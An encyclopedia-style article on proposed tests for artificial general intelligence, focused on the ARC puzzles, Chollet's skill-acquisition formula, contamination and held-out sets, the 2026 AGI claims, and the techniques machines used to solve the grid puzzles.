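# Benchmarks proposed for AGI: the ARC puzzles, and tests of physical and professional work

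## What a test for AGI has to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that could do roughly whatever a person can, unlike a calculator or a chess program, which beats people at only one thing. Researchers have proposed many tests to show when such a machine exists. The best known is ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a series of abstract puzzles and games that the computer scientist François Chollet began in 2019. Other proposed tests require a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, earn a university degree, or complete projects that companies normally pay professionals to do.

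The proposed tests differ so much because the people who proposed them mean different things by AGI. No empirical test is generally accepted, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), a review of the proposals by the AGI Society, a scholarly body with its own conference and journal.

### Rival definitions

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC tests, defines AGI as a system able "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can" (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It gives little weight to skill at a particular task. ARC Prize argues that skill depends heavily on prior knowledge and practice, so a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to any level of skill, which hides how well it would handle something new. Chollet developed this idea into a formal theory, and the ARC puzzles are based on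 it. ARC Prize (2025) also proposed a practical rule that AGI has been reached when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. A perfect score on one test can't satisfy that rule, since people may still find other such tasks.

An older line of thought judges a machine by the work it can do. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test", in which programs would have to show they could take over economically important jobs. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favoured this test over the others it discussed. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, similarly defines AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026) separates two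 requirements in that definition: the system must be capable across many kinds of work, and it must do the work without a person directing each step.

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 to treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, according to documents that The Information reported on. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), from the blog Notes from the Circus, objects to any definition based on economic value, because that value changes with demand even when the machine stays the same.

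*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a single person as the standard, defining AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". It covers ten broad abilities from a standard psychological model of human cognition, using tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. It leaves out motor skills and touch because the aim is to measure mental ability, not the quality of limbs and sensors. It also leaves out specialised job knowledge, since no educated adult has the combined know-how of all the others.

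A single system could meet some of these definitions and fail others. Suppose a company records people doing nearly every job in a country, from tax returns to warehouse shifts, and trains a machine on the recordings, with robot bodies for physical work. The machine does most jobs better than the people who held them, and without supervision, but it retains nothing new once training ends. When the tax office introduces an unfamiliar form, a human clerk reads the guidance and can handle the form by the afternoon. The machine keeps making the same mistakes until the company has collected thousands of completed forms and trained it again.

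This machine is an AGI under OpenAI's Charter, but not under ARC Prize's definition, because it needs far more experience than the clerk to learn the same skill. Hendrycks and colleagues wouldn't call it an AGI either. They reserve the name for a score of 100%, and the machine could score at most 90% because it can't store new long-term memories, which is one of their ten equally weighted abilities.

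A defender of the Charter could answer that real jobs change constantly, so a machine that can't learn on the job would soon stop outperforming anyone. Whether this is true depends on how fast the company can retrain the machine. If the company retrains it every night, the machine may outperform people for years without ever learning the way they do.

### Terms of measurement

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that anyone can compare different systems or successive versions of the same one. A score means little without a *human baseline*, the performance of some group of people on the same tasks. ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 generation of ARC, consists of games without instructions. To set its baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves for each level among the players who finished it. This excludes players who gave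 up on the level, so the baseline is probably somewhat better than the average person's performance.

Many of the systems in these comparisons are *reasoning models*, language models trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is one example. ARC Prize tested it at six levels of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max".

To play a game, a language model needs a *harness*, the software that feeds it the task, stores its notes and carries out its moves. Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carried forward only the notes Astra wrote. Its best score was 99.9% with a second harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, while the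 second measures how a model performs with the memory features its developer designed. Both scores are valid, but readers need to know which harness was used to interpret them.

The same runs illustrate *saturation*, the point at which the best systems score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Across its six effort levels, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the second harness, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness.

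*Contamination* means that test tasks, or close variants of them, have got into a model's training data. A model trained on a web page with an exam's answer key, for example, can repeat the answers without working them out. Test designers guard against this with a *held-out set* of unpublished tasks. The Astra scores above come from ARC Prize's semi-private set, which ARC Prize does not publish but uses to test outside companies' models under agreement. Some designers also keep a fully private set, which they never expose to outside models.

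Even with a held-out test set, a developer can choose which result to advertise. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, accused OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", which means running a test repeatedly under slightly different conditions in search of the highest score. As an example, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that a draft announcement OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the published version gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's own results include both figures, 98.6% for Astra's "max" setting and 99.9% for "high", so OpenAI may have swapped one genuine result for a better one. The difference here is trivial, but the same choice would matter a great deal on a test where the settings' scores are 45 points apart, as they are with the Standard harness.

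A test can meet all of these conditions and still measure the wrong thing. It has *construct validity* if it measures the ability its designers say it measures. Chess is the standard cautionary example. Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. They added a caveat, which MIRI later found, that there might be some trick to chess, as different from human thinking as a wheel is from a leg, that would win games without explaining anything about the mind. They saw no sign of such a trick. About forty years later, machines overtook the best human players, but this brought them no closer to general intelligence.

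One way to avoid the question is to define intelligence as whatever the tests measure. The psychologist Edwin Boring did this in 1923, when he wrote of the new IQ tests that "intelligence is what the tests test". This gives researchers something to score, but Notes from the Circus objects that nobody can then say what the score measures.

### The Turing test

For decades the obvious test of a thinking machine was the one Alan Turing described in 1950. A judge holds a conversation with a hidden partner, and the machine passes if the judge takes it for a human. Turing's proposal has many interpretations, and a pass means little until someone specifies how long the conversation lasts and who judges it. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in 1990, offered $100,000 for a program that could fool half the judges over 30 minutes while also interpreting sound and pictures. But MIRI noted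 in 2013 that the organisers would not set the exact conditions until a program had won a smaller prize.

The Turing test also has a problem with construct validity. The judge assesses how closely a machine resembles a person, and the machine can improve its resemblance by copying human slips and hiding whatever it does better than people. Nilsson wanted to replace the test with his employment test. Language models learn by predicting the next word in text that people wrote, so their developers are already training them for something close to human-sounding conversation. When the AGI Society compared Astra with the proposed tests, it marked Turing's as one for which there was already evidence from earlier GPT models, but the argument about AGI continued despite that evidence.

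Some researchers think it should have stopped there. "We got AGI when we started to have language," says Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). He argues that a model has to acquire a great deal of knowledge about the world to predict the next word well, and that the range of things people can ask of it then has no fixed limit. This argument doesn't depend on the model fooling a judge. He also treats generality and level of performance as separate dimensions. A calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but not very good. His position is coherent, but it requires less than any of the definitions above, which all include a human standard of performance as well as breadth.

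### The claims of 2026

These disagreements drew public attention in 2026, when several prominent people announced that AGI had arrived. By April, according to Semafor, they included the physicist who had coined the term and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. Chollet said the best models of the time scored below 1% on the newly released ARC-AGI-3.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and he ended the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Earlier in the briefing, he had called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Business Standard noted that OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in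 its launch materials. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. The Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had used the same term for it a few days earlier.

Huang was blunter, declaring that "AGI has arrived", as Revell (2026) reported on 8 September in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counted this as his second such declaration of the year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents. Huang has an interest in the claim because OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors. The AGI Society pointed out that neither he nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold.

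OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most jobs, so the relevant evidence is paid work. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which requires a model to complete workflows of many steps. These scores are weak evidence that it meets the Charter's definition. Astra does better under ARC Prize's definition, which is based on efficient learning. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, which is evidence of such learning. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, writing that the games have closed goals and deterministic rules and lack the open-endedness of the real world. The foundation had also said at the benchmark's launch that saturation would not prove AGI.

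Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims for AI, answered Huang with a list of ten very different tasks that he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They argued that a machine should complete at least eight before anyone calls it general. Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel, two veterans of AGI research, described other shortcomings to Musser. Bach said that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first, which is close to ARC Prize's complaint about skill gained from large amounts of training data. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it worked faster than he did but lacked a creative spark and did nothing he couldn't do himself.

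The heads of the rival laboratory Google DeepMind described AGI as still to come. Demis Hassabis, who defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, expected it within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*. In late November, his co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability for AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reported. On 1 December, Altman said, without proposing a test for the claim, that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

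By then Elon Musk had already claimed that superintelligence, meaning intelligence well beyond the human level, had arrived. He wrote this on 22 November, two days after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which he had produced with the company's model Claude. Musk did not wait for an independent round of technical checks, which had succeeded by 27 November, though the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, had not yet recognised the solution. He named no model and gave no evidence in the post, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

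Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that there was still no robot close to an eight-year-old child and no car able to drive itself everywhere in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice. In effect, he was applying ARC Prize's 2025 rule of choosing tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) collected replies from readers who objected that the 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training and that driverless cars already carry paying customers. Driving is also an awkward test of AGI. MIRI observed in 2013 that a researcher in the 1960s might well have taken a capable driverless car as the sign of AGI, but that Google had built one using shortcuts, such as mapping almost every road in advance.

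## What ARC measures and how its puzzles work

Chollet set out the theory behind ARC in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Because practice and built-in knowledge can both raise a system's score, he proposed measuring *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is how much skill a system gains on new tasks relative to the knowledge and experience it uses.

### Chollet's formula

For a single task, a simplified version of the formula is:

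intelligence = (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

*Skill* is the level of performance the learner reaches, such as the share of games it wins. The other three quantities come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Chollet takes the shortest program that performs the task at the required level and expresses each of the three as a share of its length.

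*Priors* are the part of that program the learner already has before training. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives during training. Examples that repeat what the learner already knows don't add to its experience. If the learner fails to learn from an example, that example counts again the next time it appears, because the information is still new. A slow learner's experience can therefore add up to several times the length of the program.

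*Generalisation difficulty* measures the gap between training and test. It is the share of the full solution that a learner would still lack if it had only its starting knowledge and the simplest strategy that handles every training situation perfectly. If the test only repeats the training, the value is zero.

Suppose a person and a computer program learn the same unfamiliar card game, and both end up winning 90% of their games. The shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long. The person already has 200 of those bits from knowing other card games. She plays ten games, receives 900 bits of new information, and learns almost everything the first time she sees it. Many situations never come up in ten games, so the simplest strategy that would have won them all lacks half of the full solution, even when combined with her earlier knowledge.

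The computer program starts with 600 bits written by its developers. It then plays 100,000 games and receives 3,900 more bits, much of which repeats the same lessons. Those games cover nearly everything the test can contain, so the program lacks only a tenth of the solution.

| | Person | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.6 |
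| Experience | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| Result | 0.45 ÷ 1.1 = 0.41 | 0.09 ÷ 4.5 = 0.02 |

The two play equally well, but the person's result is about 20 times higher. If the developers had written the whole winning strategy into the program, its generalisation difficulty and its result would both have been zero.

The full formula averages over a range of tasks, weighting each by how much the person measuring values it. It also averages over the possible courses of training. Someone who learns card games brilliantly but can't learn anything else would get a low average.

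*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people usually mean by the word. That doubt seems reasonable, since people also call a judge intelligent for how she handles a hard case after 30 years on the bench, whether or not she learned the law quickly. Chollet's definition suits the narrower purpose of distinguishing a system that can learn new things from one that has only had a lot of practice.

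### The grid puzzles

ARC is Chollet's attempt to turn this theory into a test. Each puzzle, or task, gives the solver a few worked examples. Each example is a pair of grids of coloured squares, an input and an output. Within a task, the same unstated rule turns every input into its output. The solver gets a new input grid and must produce its output. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each square has one of ten colours. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), tasks have at least two examples, and the median is three. Most tasks have one test grid, but some have more.

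The solver has to work out the size of the output grid and the colour of every square, with no list of answers to choose from. Even a ten-by-ten grid can be coloured in 10^100 ways, so guessing is hopeless. An answer counts only if every square is right. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, trace this rule to Chollet's view that an approximately correct answer is often useless in real life.

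The solver gets two attempts at each test grid; the first public contest, in 2020, allowed three. ARC Prize (2025) explains that the examples in some tasks fit more than one rule, so a solver may need a second guess, and that the extra attempt also allows for mistakes in the puzzles.

In *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes one of the harder puzzles. The grids contain several figures, and the solver has to work out what determines their colours in the output. The solver first has to pick out the figures, since a grid is only made of squares. Touching squares of the same colour form an object.

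The solver can now try out rules. The one that works is that a figure's shape determines its colour. Every blue figure is an L, even if it is stretched, turned or mirrored. The pink figures are all U-shaped, and the red ones look like a lower-case h. A rule that turns big figures blue and small ones red fails because blue figures come in different sizes. A figure's position in the grid and the direction it points don't determine its colour either.

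To answer, the solver sorts each figure in the test grid by shape. A wide U lying on its side and a small upright U in the corner must both turn pink. The attempt fails if even one square is the wrong colour. The letters are only a convenient way to describe the shapes, and someone who couldn't read could sort them just as well.

### Core knowledge

Chollet wanted puzzles that don't require anything people learn at school or from their culture. He borrowed the idea of *core knowledge* from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. It consists of basic notions that people either have at birth or acquire very early, typically before the age of four. Mitchell lists four kinds:

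- objects, which hold together and have physical properties;
- small numbers, with ideas such as "more than" and "the smallest";
- simple geometry and topology, including lines, symmetry, and whether one thing lies inside another;
- agents, which have intentions and act to reach goals.

Mitchell says that Chollet assumed only the first three when he wrote the puzzles. Chollet and his co-authors also include goal-directed behaviour among the notions a solver may need. Although the grids are static, they can show a line that bends around obstacles to reach a target, and the rule is easier to see if the solver thinks of the line as trying to get there.

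ARC deliberately leaves out language. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* points out that a puzzle using written English would put a machine at a disadvantage unless it had trained on a great deal of text. It would also disadvantage a person who didn't know English. Leaving out language is meant to keep the priors in the formula small and roughly equal for all test-takers. If a machine had special knowledge about the tasks that people lacked, its score would partly measure its developers' cleverness in supplying that knowledge.

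Some evidence suggests that the restriction works for people. For the second generation of puzzles, ARC Prize tested 407 participants from a range of professions. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports no clear, statistically significant link between performance and occupation, programming skill, mathematical background or experience with puzzles. But participants rated their own skills, and the absence of a significant link doesn't rule out a small one. All of them also came from San Diego, so the result can't show whether people from very different cultures would find the puzzles equally natural.

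### Public and hidden tasks

Chollet wrote 1,000 tasks for the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, and published 800 of them. Developers could use 400 of these to train their systems and the other 400, which are harder, to check their progress. The training tasks introduce all the core knowledge that a solver needs. ARC Prize compares them to arithmetic symbols, which a pupil must know to solve an equation but which don't give her the answer.

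ARC Prize holds back the remaining 200 tasks, in a private set and a semi-private set of 100 each. Scores on the private set have decided the contests since 2020. Entrants hand over their programs, which run without an internet connection, so the tasks never leave the organisers' control. Commercial models normally run on their developers' own computers, so ARC Prize has to send the puzzles to the company to test one. It set up the semi-private set for these tests in mid-2024.

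Even the private tasks leaked a little information through contest scores. Organisers used the same 100 tasks for four years, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants saw about 10,000 scores on them. If a team adds a method for handling mirrored patterns to its program and its score rises by one point, the team learns that at least one hidden task probably involves mirroring. One clue helps little, but after thousands of them a program may do better on those 100 tasks than on new ones.

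Solvers also generally found the public evaluation tasks easier than the private ones, so a developer whose score dropped on the private set couldn't tell how much of the drop came from overfitting and how much from harder puzzles.

### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. It kept the coloured grids and the two attempts but replaced the test puzzles, mainly because many of the old ones could be solved without anything like reasoning.

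Brute-force program search achieved this. A programmer writes a library of simple operations on grids, such as "rotate", "crop to the largest object" or "swap two colours". The computer tries combinations of these operations until one turns every example input into its output, then applies that combination to the test grid. With 100 operations there are only 10,000 sequences of two steps, which a computer can check quickly. Vahdati and colleagues note that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two reasoning steps.

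The best single entry in the 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private tasks. Researchers later found that all the entries together had solved 49%, mostly by variations on this kind of search. So nearly half of the private set could measure computing power instead of the ability to learn a new rule from three examples. ARC Prize removed every task that a 2020 entry had solved.

It then wrote new tasks with more steps and more interaction between them. Sequences of five steps from the same library number 10 billion, and each further step multiplies the total by 100. Chollet and colleagues describe four features of the new puzzles, which often occur together:

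- Several rules apply at once. In one task the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and fit each into the hole that has its shape.
- Each step depends on the one before. In another task the solver places objects one after the other, and where each one goes depends on where the last one ended up.
- Context changes the rule. The solver may have to stack shapes at the side of the grid, with the colour of their outlines deciding whether that means left or right.
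- The puzzle defines its own symbols. In one task, coloured rectangles with holes in them act as a key. A shape elsewhere in the grid takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

The last of these shows why a fixed library of operations is not enough. "Colour the shape red" is a simple operation, but a program can use it correctly only after working out that some objects in the grid carry information about others. When ARC Prize tested the reasoning models of early 2025 on the new puzzles, they checked for symmetry and identified connected elements, but didn't treat the symbols as standing for anything.

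ARC-AGI-2 has public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. ARC Prize also released 1,000 public training tasks, bringing the total to 1,360, according to Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2*. ARC Prize's later technical report mentions only 400 training tasks, carried over from the first generation. Staff compared the tasks side by side and treated two as duplicates if one program would probably solve both.

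This time ARC Prize tested the puzzles on people before using them. It kept an evaluation task only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. It then divided the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the three sets. A system that scores much higher on the public set than on the private one has therefore probably overfitted the public tasks.

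In a set of 120 tasks, each task is worth about 0.8 percentage points. A system able to solve half of all such puzzles could easily score 45% or 55% on a particular set, so small differences between systems' scores mean little. Chollet and colleagues also advise against drawing conclusions from scores below 5% (fewer than six tasks), since a system can solve that many through shallow tricks that happen to fit.

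### From the formula to a percentage

An ARC score is the percentage of tasks solved, which is very different from Chollet's formula. Nobody can compute the formula exactly, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that solves a task. A researcher can find a short program and treat its length as an upper limit, but can't in general rule out every shorter program, because Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will ever stop. The priors would be especially hard to estimate for a large language model, because it isn't clear how much of the solution to a given puzzle its billions of parameters already contain.

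Chollet's answer is to control these quantities through the test's design instead of measuring them. Since the puzzles need only core knowledge, everyone should start with similar priors. Since each puzzle has its own rule, the only relevant experience should be the two or three examples that come with it. If both quantities stay small and roughly equal across test-takers, a higher percentage should mean more efficient learning. Chollet acknowledged in the 2019 paper that ARC did not measure generalisation difficulty and that nobody had yet established the test's validity.

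The design depends on developers not giving models large amounts of extra experience, but they have an inexpensive way to provide it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third generation of ARC, describes the method. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles similar to the public ones and solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. The hidden tasks remain secret, but the model has practised on so many similar puzzles that it may have little left to work out.

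Suppose two systems each solve 60 of the 120 private tasks, for a score of 50%. One has seen only the public training set, while the other has trained on five million invented puzzles. The second system would score far lower under Chollet's formula, because its experience is much greater and the practice puzzles have narrowed the gap between training and test.

The foundation believes that something like this has happened with the first two generations of ARC, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in which ARC Prize sent the grids as rows of numbers without mentioning ARC or saying which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as in the standard ARC colour code. This is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC puzzles, but not that anyone leaked the hidden ones,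 since the public tasks use the same code and ARC Prize published many of them for training. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell how much this exposure raises a model's score.

They have responded in two ways. One is to make the hidden tasks differ more from anything public, which they now regard as necessary for testing real generalisation, but this makes public and private scores less comparable. In ARC-AGI-2 they had deliberately made the two sets statistically alike to keep scores comparable, which also meant that practice on imitations of the public tasks was good practice for the private ones.

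They also responded by reporting each system's cost per task alongside its score, starting with ARC-AGI-2. Brute-force search could eventually solve any ARC puzzle given unlimited computing power, and reporting the cost makes it possible to spot a system that succeeds this way. ARC Prize reports $17 per task for its human panel, based on what it paid participants, though it believes people could do the work for $2 to $5. Cost per task includes solving each puzzle and anything the system learns from the examples, but not its earlier months of training, or a person's childhood and schooling. It therefore provides only a small part of the information missing from the percentage score.

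Another objection is that the list of core knowledge comes from human psychology. A person easily recognises the objects in a coloured picture, thanks to evolution and years of handling things. A model that receives rows of numbers has to learn the idea of an object from its training. A machine with different priors could in principle learn very efficiently and still fail at these puzzles, in which case its low score would show only that its priors were unlike ours. The public training tasks are meant to teach the missing concepts, but 400 puzzles, or even 1,000, are a poor substitute for years of childhood experience.

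Chollet accepts that the test is built around people. In the 2019 paper he argued that intelligence only makes sense relative to some range of tasks, and that a fair comparison requires systems with similar priors. No test could favour every possible mind equally, so a designer has to choose a reference point. ARC Prize chose the human mind because it is the only existing example of general intelligence. This argument is convincing for a test of AGI, since AGI is itself defined by comparison with people, but it would be much weaker for a test of animal intelligence. Chollet also conceded that psychologists may not fully understand core knowledge and that ARC may not capture it well.

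The puzzles also cover only a small part of the range of tasks that the formula is supposed to average over. A system might learn the rules of coloured grids efficiently and still be slow to learn a language, a trade or the habits of a new colleague. ARC Prize accordingly claims little for a high score. It treats success on ARC-AGI-1 as a yes-or-no result, showing that a system has at least some ability to adapt to new problems. When ARC-AGI-2 came out, The Decoder reported that the developers thought a system could solve both benchmarks without being an AGI.

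## How machines came to solve the grid puzzles

In 2020, the best program solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. In December 2026, four teams passed 85% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 with systems that ran offline on modest hardware. Between those dates, developers found several ways for a machine to work out a rule from two or three examples, and many of the strongest systems combine them.

### Searching for a short program

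The brute-force search used in most of the 2020 entries becomes too slow when a rule has many steps. Several programs may also fit the same examples but produce different outputs for the test grid.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* tackled both problems in 2026 with AlexNot, a system that has no neural network. AlexNot penalises each candidate program for its errors and its complexity. Suppose that in every example a red square slides to the right-hand edge. One program moves the square right until it reaches the edge. Another lists where the square ended up in each example. Both reproduce the examples perfectly, but the list is useless for a new grid. AlexNot rejects it because it is longer. To avoid checking every combination, AlexNot varies the best programs it has found so far, using pattern-matchers based on core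 knowledge to guide the search.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger compare this with the top three scores of 2025 on the private tasks, the lowest of which was 12.64%. The comparison may make AlexNot look better than it is, since developers can look at public tasks while they build a system. It is still a surprisingly good result for symbolic search on puzzles that ARC Prize had selected to be hard to solve by brute force.

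### Training on the puzzle itself

Language models were little help at first. Chollet and colleagues note that developers scaled them up more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best ARC-AGI-1 score stayed around 34%. A conventional network stops learning when its training ends, but every ARC puzzle has a new rule.

Teams in the 2024 contest got around this by letting their networks keep learning during the test. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). MindsAI scored 55.5% but didn't publish its code, so it couldn't win a prize. First place went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%.

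Training requires questions with known answers, and a test puzzle comes with only two or three solved examples. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, who won a paper prize that year, made more training questions by hiding one example's output and training the network to produce it from the remaining examples. A puzzle with three examples gives three questions. Rotating and reflecting the grids gives eight versions of each, or 24 in all, and swapping the colours gives many more. If the original rule makes objects fall to the bottom, a rotated version makes them fall to the left, so the network trains on the same idea in a new form.

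The ARChitects also trained their network on each test puzzle's examples. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) summarises their method for then choosing an answer. The network writes a grid as text, one piece at a time, with a probability for each possible continuation. The system follows every branch whose combined probability stays above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 10%, for instance, if the network gives a square a 60% chance of being red, 38% blue and 2% green, the system explores red and blue and drops green.

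This produces several complete grids as candidate answers. The system then rotates or reflects the puzzle together with each candidate, and checks the probability the network assigns to the answer in each view. A correct answer should score well in every view, while a wrong answer that scores well in one view may score poorly in others.

The winners of ARC Prize's top paper prize in 2024 combined two networks, one trained to write a program for each puzzle and the other to produce the answer grid directly. A program can be tested on the puzzle's examples. Direct prediction can't be checked this way, but it doesn't require the network to write the rule as code.

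NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, also relied on test-time training to win the 2025 contest, the first to use ARC-AGI-2. The team scored 24.03% with a network of about four billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. They followed the ARChitects' design but first trained the network on 3.26 million samples, including many synthetic puzzles. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%. They had replaced their old network with one that can revise a grid repeatedly instead of writing it once from start to finish.

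Case and Danger later combined AlexNot with NVARC's system and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. This is only modest evidence that the symbolic search helped, because Nguyen and Trinh measured NVARC's released model at 28.96% on average, and repeated runs of the same set-up had a standard deviation of about two points.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o3-preview scored 75.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks in December 2024, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. It was a reasoning model, which can write out a possible rule, check it against the examples, and try another if it fails, all before answering. Its parameters don't change during the test, so any adaptation to the puzzle happens in the text it generates.

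Developers can improve this process by training a model on its own successes. Nguyen and Trinh did this on a small scale with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They had it attempt puzzles with known answers, selected 1,036 pieces of reasoning that ended in exactly the right grid, and trained the model on them. Selecting by the answer alone can also reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach it.

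More reasoning generally costs more, and some of it is wasted. Chollet and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, for one ARC-AGI-1 task, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 for the same task. Extra reasoning can still raise the score on a whole test. ARC Prize scored Qwen3.8-27B at 22.8% on ARC-AGI-2 with low reasoning effort and 42.4% with its "xhigh" setting. The model was the same, so the improvement came from what it did during the test.

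At first, these models could solve almost none of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. The released version of o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. By the end of that year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize verified all four results.

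### Loops that test and revise a program

A reasoning model can make mistakes when it checks its own work in text, and running a program is a more reliable check. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write many Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. He reported scoring 50% on ARC-AGI-1.

Later systems use the errors as well as the successes, in a process called a *refinement loop*. For example, a puzzle might require each shape to take the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. A model might first write a program that copies the colour of the nearest rectangle. The harness runs the program on three examples. The first two outputs are right, but one shape in the third is the wrong colour. The harness sends this error back to the model, which writes a new program that counts the holes. The new program reproduces all three examples,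 so the harness runs it on the test grid.

Jeremy Berman's system keeps a collection of candidate solutions and repeatedly improves the better ones. He first had models write the solutions in Python, then switched to plain English instructions. With xAI's Grok 4, the English version scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). Eric Pang used Python and added a growing library of useful program pieces, so that work on one puzzle could help with later ones. His system scored 77.1% and 26.0%, at an estimated $2.56 per ARC-AGI-1 task. SOAR trains the model on the record of its own search, which makes it better at writing programs. It solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks using open models.

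The start-up Poetiq built a loop that has a commercial model write code, runs the code, prompts the model for corrections, and combines the results of several independent runs, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. ARC Prize verified that this raised Gemini 3 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% in late 2025. The cost per task rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31.

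Passing the examples doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Suppose the correct rule is to find the shape with two holes, and in every example that shape is also the largest. A program that looks for the largest shape will pass the examples but may fail on the test grid. A loop has no error to correct here, because the wrong rule fits every example it can check.

### Very small networks

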